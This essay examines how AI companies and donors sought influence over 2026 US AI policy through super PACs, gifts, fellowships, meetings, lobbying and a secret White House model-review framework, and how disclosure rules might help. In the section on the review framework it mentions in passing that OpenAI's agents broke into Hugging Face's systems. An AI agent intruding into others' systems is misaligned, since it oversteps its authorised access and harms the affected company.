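Most of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The industry's super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats before the November 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Nearly all of the money came from two networks.

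**Leading the Future** wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the group planned to spend $125 million in 2026. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million left.

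**Public First** wants stronger AI safeguards. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

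Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the February donation as money for candidates. Anthropic (2026) said in July that the group could use the two donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence an election. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational advertising, the group can spend more of its other money on candidates. Anthropic also wants governments to have a way to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such a rule would apply to Anthropic and its competitors, some of which may be less prepared for it.

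The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not obviously give the industry a friendlier congressman.

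After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated a week before the November vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of Leading the Future's money went to candidates in safe seats. It follows the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only ten of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Money given to a certain winner cannot change who holds the seat, but it might still help the donor get a meeting later.

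Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over data centres. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

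Election results may not show the effect of threatened spending. Kalla and Broockman compare studying only the money donors have spent to judging the role of guns in robberies by counting only the guns that robbers fired. A legislator who drops an AI bill for fear of an $8 million campaign would not appear in any filing. The threat may be weaker now that so many of the industry's candidates have lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had helped draw attention to AI.

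The filings are incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Gifts to the president's causes

Members of Congress do not take part in decisions about individual model releases, so a lab may have more to gain from the president's goodwill than from theirs. Trump's second inaugural committee reported raising about $239 million. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia gave it $1 million each, as did Altman personally. In September 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. The following month the White House named Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the donors to the ballroom Trump is building there, but did not publish how much each gave.

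Research on corporate donations is a poor guide to gifts like these. A $25 million gift is 5,000 times the most that a company's political action committee can give a candidate in one election, and a president can do much more for a donor than a single member of Congress can. But Trump cannot run for president again, so he has less need of campaign money for himself.

The government's treatment of the labs doesn't show whether donations affect its decisions. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 nine months after the Brockmans' gift, so the gift did not buy an exemption. Anthropic, whose political money has gone to supporters of regulation, fared worse, but its dispute with the Pentagon could explain its supply-chain risk label on its own. With only two companies to compare, which differ in many other ways, outsiders cannot separate the effect of money from the effect of that dispute.

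### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a better documented case, though it concerns a state law rather than a single model. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. In December, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the text with wording almost identical to SB 53, a California law on the same subject, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the original bill that month on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

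The table combines comparisons from IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
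| Safety plan | Published before a model's release | Published, but not necessarily before release |
| Test for a large developer | Based on computing power | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Same |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The bill as passed also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban, so it is mainly a transparency law.

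Industry did not get everything it wanted. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had backed lobbying for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025), but the bill became law. Lawmakers also won back some of the provisions Hochul had wanted to remove (City & State, 2025). The final law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

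The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Tech:NYC wanted the bill to look more like California's law, and Hochul proposed changing it in that way. Supporters of the bill had held a fundraiser for her too. One industry group spent at least $300,000 on fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Universities also joined the push against the bill (*New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*), and Hochul might have seen them as more neutral than the companies.

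Leading the Future's campaign against Bores may also have put pressure on the governor. Fox News quotes him as saying that he took it as "a message to the governor", because she might fear becoming the next target. But he had a reason to present himself as the victim of a wider campaign.

The timing is suspicious, but there are other possible explanations. Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict technology. California's governor had signed SB 53 that September, which gave her a ready-made text and a respectable argument for sparing companies two sets of rules. Trump was also about to sign an order against state AI laws, and a law that matched California's might have seemed easier to defend. City & State adds that California had changed its own bill substantially at the urging of AI developers. If so, New York could have adopted the industry's preferences by copying that bill, even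 without any donations to Hochul.

The fundraisers probably helped both sides put their case to the governor or her staff, as one would expect from Kalla and Broockman's results. No public evidence shows that the fundraisers caused the rewrite, but dated drafts could help show whether they did. If Hochul's staff chose the California text before the industry fundraisers, those events could hardly have caused the choice. If her staff were ready to accept the original bill until shortly after the industry fundraisers, the case for influence would be much stronger.

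### Charities that pay for fellows and research

Donors who worry about AI's dangers also pay people to work on policy. The best known is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology specialists and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon's fellows were working on AI in several congressional offices and departments. It also reported that the foundation had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a think tank whose staff had contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI.

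A fellowship may provide more valuable access than a donor's half-hour meeting, because a fellow can spend a year in an office, see drafts early and write the memo that a senator reads before a hearing. The charity also has ties to the industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the charity, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Critics argue that the charity's grants lead officials to focus on distant catastrophes rather than harms that AI already causes, and that the rules it favours would be easiest for the leading labs to meet.

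Defenders of the fellowships reply that government badly needs people who understand the technology and often cannot pay them enough. Fellows answer to the officials they work for, and Horizon says it does not take positions on policy. Outside groups have also long funded fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, and in 2023 it placed a group of AI fellows there with support from companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

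The point about expertise is strong. The reply that nobody tells fellows what to think is weaker, because a funder can influence policy just by choosing whom to pay. If a foundation supports people who already fear catastrophic risks and nobody pays for specialists in areas such as discrimination or jobs, officials will hear more about catastrophe even if every fellow is sincere. Bertrand and colleagues offer this as the innocent explanation for corporate grants, and it deserves the same scrutiny when the donor's motives are good. Fellowships are more transparent, though, because the office that takes a fellow normally knows who is paying, while an agency reading a charity's comment may not know about the grant behind it.

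Think tanks are closer to the charities in *Hall of Mirrors*, and researchers could test them the same way, by comparing what each one told the government about AI before and after a large grant. The test would work equally well for grants from Anthropic, Meta or Coefficient Giving. Fellows are harder to study because most of what they write is internal advice, which is either never released or released under someone else's name.

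## Private meetings and private drafts

Donations seem to buy better meetings, but a meeting is worth little to a company unless it leads to something. Several American agencies have kept lists of the outsiders their officials met. A typical entry gives a date, some names and perhaps a subject, but not what anyone said. Researchers have compared these lists with the agencies' later rules and with companies' share prices.

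### Who gets the meetings

American regulators published logs of their meetings with outsiders while they were writing the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied the logs for the period before the first draft appeared in October 2011. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for roughly nine in ten meetings. By contrast, most of the about 8,000 public comment letters were form letters calling for a strict rule.

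Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, found an even larger gap at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution and counted the calls, meetings and letters that the agency had recorded before it published each draft. Industry averaged about 84 of these contacts per rule, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one. The agency had usually been discussing a draft with the affected companies for a long time before environmental groups could read it.

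Some of this contact was unavoidable because the law required the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving, and the companies had the figures. Government testers similarly depend on AI labs to learn how a model works. A lopsided contact log is therefore good evidence of who had the chance to persuade officials, but not of whether they succeeded.

### What follows a meeting

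The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews important regulations before agencies publish them, and it lists the outsiders who meet with it about them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Lobbying at OMB was associated with changes to the text. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. OMB review may be the closest parallel to a release decision, since in both cases officials near the president can alter an agency's work after hearing from a few visitors.

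*All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) matched the Obama administration's White House visitor logs to the names of corporate executives and found more than 2,000 meetings between 2009 and 2015. Adjusted for general market movements, a company's shares gained just under 1% from about two weeks before a meeting with a key policymaker to eight weeks after it. That is about three times the largest average benefit from donations compatible with Fowler and colleagues' results. Brown and Huang also found some evidence that the visitors' companies later won more government contracts and got regulatory relief.

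Libgober (2020) looked at a shorter period in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*. He found that companies that had met the Federal Reserve before it proposed new financial rules did better on the stock market when a proposal came out than similar companies that had not. Price changes just after an announcement are more likely to reflect the rule itself than changes over ten weeks, when other news about a company may also affect its stock price.

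Another study, *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (Fisman, Fisman and colleagues, 2012), tested whether investors valued the ties that some companies had to Dick Cheney through their boards of directors. If investors had valued them, the companies' shares should have fallen on news of his heart attacks and risen when his ticket's chances of winning improved. The estimated value of the ties was close to zero in every test, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect.

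### Why companies with meetings may do better anyway

Companies ask for meetings when they expect to gain something, so the companies that get meetings might have done well without them. Suppose 100 companies are waiting for decisions from the White House, and 20 of them have reason to expect a favourable one. Those 20 ask for meetings to settle the details. When the decisions come out, their shares rise by 1% and the other companies' shares don't move. A researcher would find that companies with meetings outperformed the rest by 1%, even if officials had decided before the meetings took place.

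Share prices can also understate the benefit of meetings. If companies in trouble ask for meetings to limit the damage, their shares may fall even though the meetings helped.

Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for this with a statistical model that first estimates which rules attract lobbying, but the correction is reliable only if the model's assumptions are. Brown and Huang used the 2016 election, when Donald Trump's victory, which few investors expected, suddenly made contacts in the Obama administration less useful. Over the next few days, shares in companies that had had access to that administration returned about 0.8 percentage points less than shares in similar companies. This is better evidence than the share prices around the meetings, though some of these companies may also have depended on policies that Trump had promised to reverse.

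The Cheney study deals with the problem best, because the timing of a heart attack doesn't depend on a company's plans. But it measured who knew Cheney rather than who met with him. Perhaps knowing an official helps a company little until it has a particular request. If so, the studies do not conflict, and a call about a pending release would matter more than years of socializing.

AI releases are too few for these methods. Comparing successive drafts with the changes each company asked for would be more useful. The US review framework of August 2026 would be a good candidate, but the government has published neither the drafts nor the companies' requests.

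### The review framework of August 2026

The executive order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. By early July they were negotiating standards with AI companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios) reported that officials shared a draft with selected companies, which sent back proposed edits, or "red lines".

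On 4 August, staff from the companies went to the White House to go through the finished text. Officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so even the participating companies have had to rely largely on memory.

The guests included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies", according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) adds Google and puts the total at more than ten. But a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, and *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. Perhaps a few small companies attended but most were not invited.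 It is also unclear whether everyone who attended had seen the earlier draft.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, and one source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

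During a review of up to 30 days, the lab would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The limits on employees burden the labs, which use their own unreleased models for research and coding. If the companies had written the framework for themselves, they would probably have left these limits out. The vague definition could help a lab argue that its model is not covered, but it also lets officials insist that the model is covered.

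The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. The omission was conspicuous because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only weeks earlier. Companies had an interest in avoiding public reports, but no public evidence shows that they asked for the omission or that the earlier draft included such a process. The draft and the companies' edits would show whether either is true.

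#### Open models

The main developers disagreed about whether the government should review open models, which anyone can download and modify. Before the framework was final, officials were considering a joint request from OpenAI and Anthropic that it cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to one source in Axios' *AI+ Government*. Both companies mainly sell access to closed models, so they would have gained from equal treatment. They also had a good safety argument, since an attacker can misuse an open model as well as a closed one, and nobody can withdraw an open model after release.

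Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft had publicly opposed early restrictions on open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The finished framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.

Huang's meeting may not have decided the matter, since companies often ask for meetings when officials are already inclined to agree with them. The administration had encouraged open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and American reviewers could not have made Chinese developers submit their models. Whatever the reason, the two labs with the most at stake in the review did not get everything they wanted.

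Developers outside the meeting escaped review, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one voluntarily, or what would happen if they did. But an exempt company that is trying to catch up with the leaders can release models quickly with fewer obstacles.

#### The fight over publication

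A White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, quotes the remark in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in its lawsuit for the records. It requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In the memorandum, it argues that the June order classifies only the benchmark for testing models, not the framework.

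In mid-September the government responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the evaluation framework "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

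On 30 October the government gave Protect Democracy a list of 30 records, 60 pages in all, that it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what was on the list:

- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a draft executive order dated 24 May;
- 28 messages to AI labs, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

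The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption for classified information. This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, though officials may have classified the text later, or classified only part of it. The government also claimed protection for internal deliberations, which seems a weak reason to withhold a finished text that officials had already shown to the companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

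The government has a better case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It explained that it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists that labs had submitted, and a lab's competitors would like to see those lists. But the explanation also shows that labs send in lists of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. The first message is dated the day after Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

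The draft order is dated three days after Trump cancelled the signing and nine days before he signed the final version, so it might show whether the government's 90 days had already been cut to 30.

Pressure to publish the framework came from both left and right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump on 9 September. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller labs at a disadvantage and could enable regulatory capture. In October two Democratic senators asked officials about industry influence on the text, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

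A small lab can't comply with a rule it has never read or argue that the rule is unfair. This harms the lab whether or not the suspicion of regulatory capture is correct, which nobody outside the process can yet test.

### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union publishes more about who meets its officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation. It reported in *Byte by Byte* (2023) that 84 of them (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Wei and colleagues cite a lower industry share, 77%. In the European Parliament, the industry share of members' meetings on AI rose from 56% in 2019–2022 to 66% in 2023.

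These shares resemble Krawiec's figure for the Volcker rule, and like that figure they don't measure whether the meetings changed the outcome. A company that asks five times for an exemption and never gets it adds five meetings to the count. Although industry had most of the meetings, the final act still contained the binding duties that Mistral and other companies had opposed.

Perrigo (2023), in Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used records released under the EU's access law. The records show that OpenAI told officials in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Parliament's later text did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk, and it included some other changes that OpenAI had proposed. Other companies had made similar arguments, so the match does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. But readers can compare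 OpenAI's request with the result, which nobody can do for the American framework.

The code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the act. Independent experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025 with nearly 1,000 participants. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that the developers had special workshops with the experts leading the work. In other sessions, civil society groups often had to compete for attention by voting online for the questions they wanted answered.

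The Commission published three drafts before the final code, however, so people without an invitation could see what was changing. For example, the second draft, of December 2024, required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third, of March 2025, made that assessment optional. Critics objected, although the drafts did not show who had asked for the change. The Commission published no further draft before the final code in July, so the last four months of negotiation are harder to follow.

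### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can also draft legislation and offer it to lawmakers. In 2026, Anthropic wrote a confidential AI safety bill and circulated it in the US Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

Anthropic had already published its general position in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted mandatory independent safety tests for the most powerful models and legal authority for the government to block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic also urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one.

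The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) described the draft and the reaction to it. On three points it can be compared with the June proposal:

| Subject | Public proposal, June 2026 | Confidential draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Mandatory and independent | Evaluators would not need a licence |
| Blocking a release | Government could block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks | Government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent |
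| State laws | Congress should not block them without a rigorous federal law | The bill would override some of them |

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The requirement to go to court is probably the draft's most important limit. A government tester may find that a model can help someone design a pathogen but be unable to show that anyone is about to do so. Under the draft, that finding might not be enough to stop the release. There is a case for involving a judge. Officials who can block a model on their own could use that power against a company they dislike, and Anthropic had recently been in court over its treatment by the Pentagon. But a judge could check the government's evidence without requiring the danger to be imminent.

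The draft does not directly contradict Anthropic's public proposals. The June proposal also needed a legal procedure for blocking a model, and the company's position allows a federal law to override state laws if the federal law is rigorous enough, though critics disputed that the draft was. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Circulating a draft is an ordinary part of lobbying, and a kind of help that Hall and Deardorff call a subsidy. But busy congressional staff may overlook a word such as "imminent", which can matter more than the rest of the page.

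Even without the leak, critics could have objected to the bill later, because a member of Congress would have had to introduce it and anyone could have read it before a vote. Officials finished the review framework without any such public stage, so a company that had asked them in July to change one word would never have had to defend the request publicly.

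## What disclosure changes

Suppose an investor phones a White House aide and asks the aide to hold back a rival lab's model for two weeks, and the government does so. The government could publish three kinds of information about this. Disclosure of interests would show that the investor owns shares in a competing lab. Disclosure of contacts would show that the two spoke, when, and what the investor wanted. Disclosure of reasons would show why the government held the model back.

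American law requires officials to disclose a fair amount about their interests, but the June 2026 order does not require them to publish their contacts with companies about a model or their reasons for a release decision. Most of the public argument about David Sacks concerned his investments, but a complete list of them would not have revealed that he called Trump on 21 May.

### Interests

Senior American officials file a public financial report when they take office, once a year after that, and when they leave. They list outside jobs, larger debts and any investment worth more than $1,000, and they must also report most share trades within 45 days. They give values in ranges, such as $5 million to $25 million, so two officials with the same entry could have very different amounts at stake.

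In Britain, MPs declare shareholdings worth over £70,000, and smaller ones if the stake exceeds 15% of the company or might reasonably seem to influence the MP. Ministers declare other holdings only if the holdings are relevant to their job. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) calls for a lower threshold, and for the government to publish what it does about each conflict. Publishing the government's response seems more useful, because a reader who learns that an official owns shares in a lab will want to know whether the official stayed out of decisions about it.

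Lobbyists disclose their clients and any senior government jobs they used to hold. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample of their reports each year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that 22% of quarterly reports may have left out a former government post.

None of these disclosure measures covers a founder who calls the president. But a form would add little in that case, because the founder's interest is usually obvious; Trump already knew, for example, that Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta.

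### Contacts

The White House already lists the outsiders it meets about pending regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, keeps the list under Executive Order 12866 (1993). According to OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure*, the office must disclose all substantive communications with people outside the executive branch about a rule under review. When its head or a designated deputy meets them, it publishes the date, subject and participants, along with any written material the visitors provide. A company can often read a competitor's written arguments this way, but it cannot learn from the log what the competitor said aloud.

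The order also covers telephone calls, but a review of OIRA's published records by the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, suggested the office was not following its own policy on disclosing them.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, has a stricter system. It allows private contact freely in some proceedings and prohibits it in others. In a third class, which the FCC calls "permit-but-disclose", outsiders may speak to officials privately but must then report the conversation. According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, they must list everyone who took part and summarise the data and arguments they presented. The summary must generally be "more than a one or two sentence description", and a list of topics is not enough.

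Visitors who must file a summary of what they told FCC officials normally have two business days to do so and must send those officials a copy, according to the FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?*. The officials can then notice if a visitor left out an embarrassing argument.

The table compares these two systems with those of Canada, Britain and the European Commission.

| System | Who reports | Minimum content | Timing | Important gap |
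|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIRA log | The office | Date, participants, subject; visitors' documents | No fixed deadline for the public log | Arguments made only aloud |
| FCC summary | The outsider | Participants, data and arguments | Two business days | Exempt contacts, including some on national security |
| Canadian monthly report | The lobbyist or employer | Date, official's name, subject | By the 15th of the next month | Most conversations that nobody arranged in advance |
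| British meeting lists | Each department | Date, organisation, purpose | Three to six months later in practice | WhatsApp messages; special advisers' meetings with most companies |
| European Commission meeting lists | The Commission | Date, organisation, subject | Two weeks | Spontaneous and purely private encounters |

The timing of disclosure determines whether anyone can answer a claim before officials act on it. None of these systems covered Sacks's call to Trump on Thursday 21 May 2026. If a rule like the FCC's had applied, a summary would have been due on Tuesday 26 May, after a public holiday on Monday. Supporters of the 90-day window would then have had a week to reply before Trump signed an order with a 30-day window. Under Canada's rules, a report would have been due on 15 June, nearly two weeks after the signing. Under Britain's, one might have appeared between August and November.

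A report filed promptly can still be useless if its entries are vague. A rival can answer a specific entry, such as "asked the White House to cut the testing period from 90 days to 14", but not "discussion of AI policy".

Britain's disclosures have problems with both timing and content. Local Government Lawyer's *Report on government transparency releases suggests “enormous room for improvement”* describes research by three campaign groups for the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the country's new standards watchdog. The groups found that departments had become more punctual since late 2024 but still used generic descriptions, against official guidance. The lists omitted meetings that the researchers knew about from other sources, and the records of ministers' meetings alone were spread over 24 places each quarter.

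In July 2026 the commission recommended monthly reporting and a single website where lobbyists and departments would enter their contacts. These disclosures would cover WhatsApp messages and informal meetings, such as those at party conferences. Spotlight on Corruption also reports that the commission suggested raising the maximum fine for lobbyists who break the rules from £7,500 to £75,000.

Requiring both officials and companies to report their contacts would help most with calls on private phones. An official can leave a call out of a log, and nobody may ever notice. If the company must report the same call, someone can find the omission by comparing the two lists. Both sides could still keep the call secret by leaving it out, but each would have to trust the other to break the rule.

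### Reasons

Executive Order 12866 also requires OIRA to make public the documents it exchanges with an agency during a review. Readers can compare the agency's draft with the resulting text and see what changed, though they may still have to guess why.

Officials have disagreed about when this duty begins. Congress's auditors once recommended that the White House also disclose changes made while OIRA was looking at a draft "informally", before the official review. John Graham, then head of OIRA, replied that neither the law nor the order required this. The Project On Government Oversight objected in *OMB Violates President's Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking* that he had ignored the plain words of the order. Whoever was right, officials who want privacy have a reason to settle as much as possible before the duty begins. In a review of an AI model, they could do this by discussing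 the model with the lab before the lab formally submits it.

The government could publish a short statement of reasons for a release decision. If the White House asked a lab to wait, the statement could give the date of the request, the length of the delay and the type of danger officials were worried about. Outsiders could then ask whether the White House treated a similar model from another lab in the same way. But officials can write a respectable reason for a decision they made as a favour, so the statement would be more useful alongside a list of the people who had contacted them.

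### People who stay off the register

A register can look complete while missing much of the activity it was designed to record. *How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (LaPira, 2013) describes an estimate of how much the American register misses. LaPira and Herschel Thomas drew a random sample from a commercial directory of people who work in Washington lobbying and related jobs, and student assistants looked up what these people did.

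LaPira and Thomas sampled 367 of the directory's 31,967 entries for 2012. They classified 285 of these people as lobbyists in the broad sense that someone paid them to influence policy. Of the 285, 34% were not registered and another 18% were registered but reported no lobbying that year, so about 52% reported nothing, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Scaling the sample up to the whole directory gives 11,850 active registered lobbyists, close to the true figure of 12,389, which suggests that the sample was fairly representative.

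If unreported work cost as much per person as reported work, organisations spent about $6.7 billion on influencing the federal government in 2012, twice what they disclosed. That is a big assumption, because people who do not register may do much less lobbying. The estimate also includes people who are not legally required to register because they write reports or plan campaigns without contacting officials. It is therefore stronger evidence that the register covers only part of the influence business than that half of Washington's lobbyists break the law.

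Former congressional staff were more likely than other former officials to report their work, and former federal agency staff were less likely. LaPira suggests that people in Washington consider it lobbying to argue over a bill in Congress, but not to argue over a regulation at an agency. If so, the register is probably least complete where it would matter for release decisions.

Some people also left the register when registration became more burdensome. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 made lobbyists report every quarter instead of twice a year and lengthened the period in which some former members of Congress could not lobby. d'Este and colleagues found hardly any unregistered former congressional staff and members at large lobbying firms before 2005, but strong growth from 2007. Suspecting that their data had missed earlier cases, they traced about 300 people who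 had left Congress between 2004 and 2007 and found that very few had joined lobbying firms, which suggests that the increase was real. The numbers were small, however, with 43 unregistered former staff and members at 129 large firms.

Lobbyists may also have left the register for reasons other than the 2007 law. President Obama restricted the hiring of lobbyists into government in 2009, but *New Report Finds that Lobbyists' Deregistration Peaked in 2008* (Adams, 2010) points out that lobbyists were already leaving the register before he took office. The economy was also weak. Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013) reported on a study of about 1,700 lobbyists who had stopped filing, 46% of whom still worked for the same employer. Some may have kept lobbying without reporting it. One told the newspaper that he had stopped filing because most of his work had moved to state governments.

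Enforcement does little to find lobbyists who fail to register. GAO reports that most lobbyists who file can document what they report, with support for the stated income or expenses in 94% of cases, but the law does not require its auditors to look for unregistered lobbyists. In early 2026 the prosecutor's office responsible for enforcement had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work, with lawyers available when needed. Officials there said they had adequate resources, though their process starts with missing reports from people already on the register.

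The FCC avoids part of this problem because its rule applies to individual conversations, however little of the caller's time goes to lobbying. Someone who makes one call in a permit-but-disclose proceeding must report it. By contrast, a chief executive can call the White House about a model several times without approaching the 20% threshold for lobbyists.

### Advice from people with disclosed conflicts

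Telling a person that an adviser has a conflict of interest can make the advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment they published in 2005, which Cain describes in his dissertation. They recruited 147 students and asked some to estimate the value of coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value.

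The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Estimator told? | Average advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
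| High estimate | No | $20.16 |
| High estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than those who did not know about it, and their advisers earned more. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) offers two explanations. Some advisers exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they hear. Others feel that biased advice is fair once the listener has been warned.

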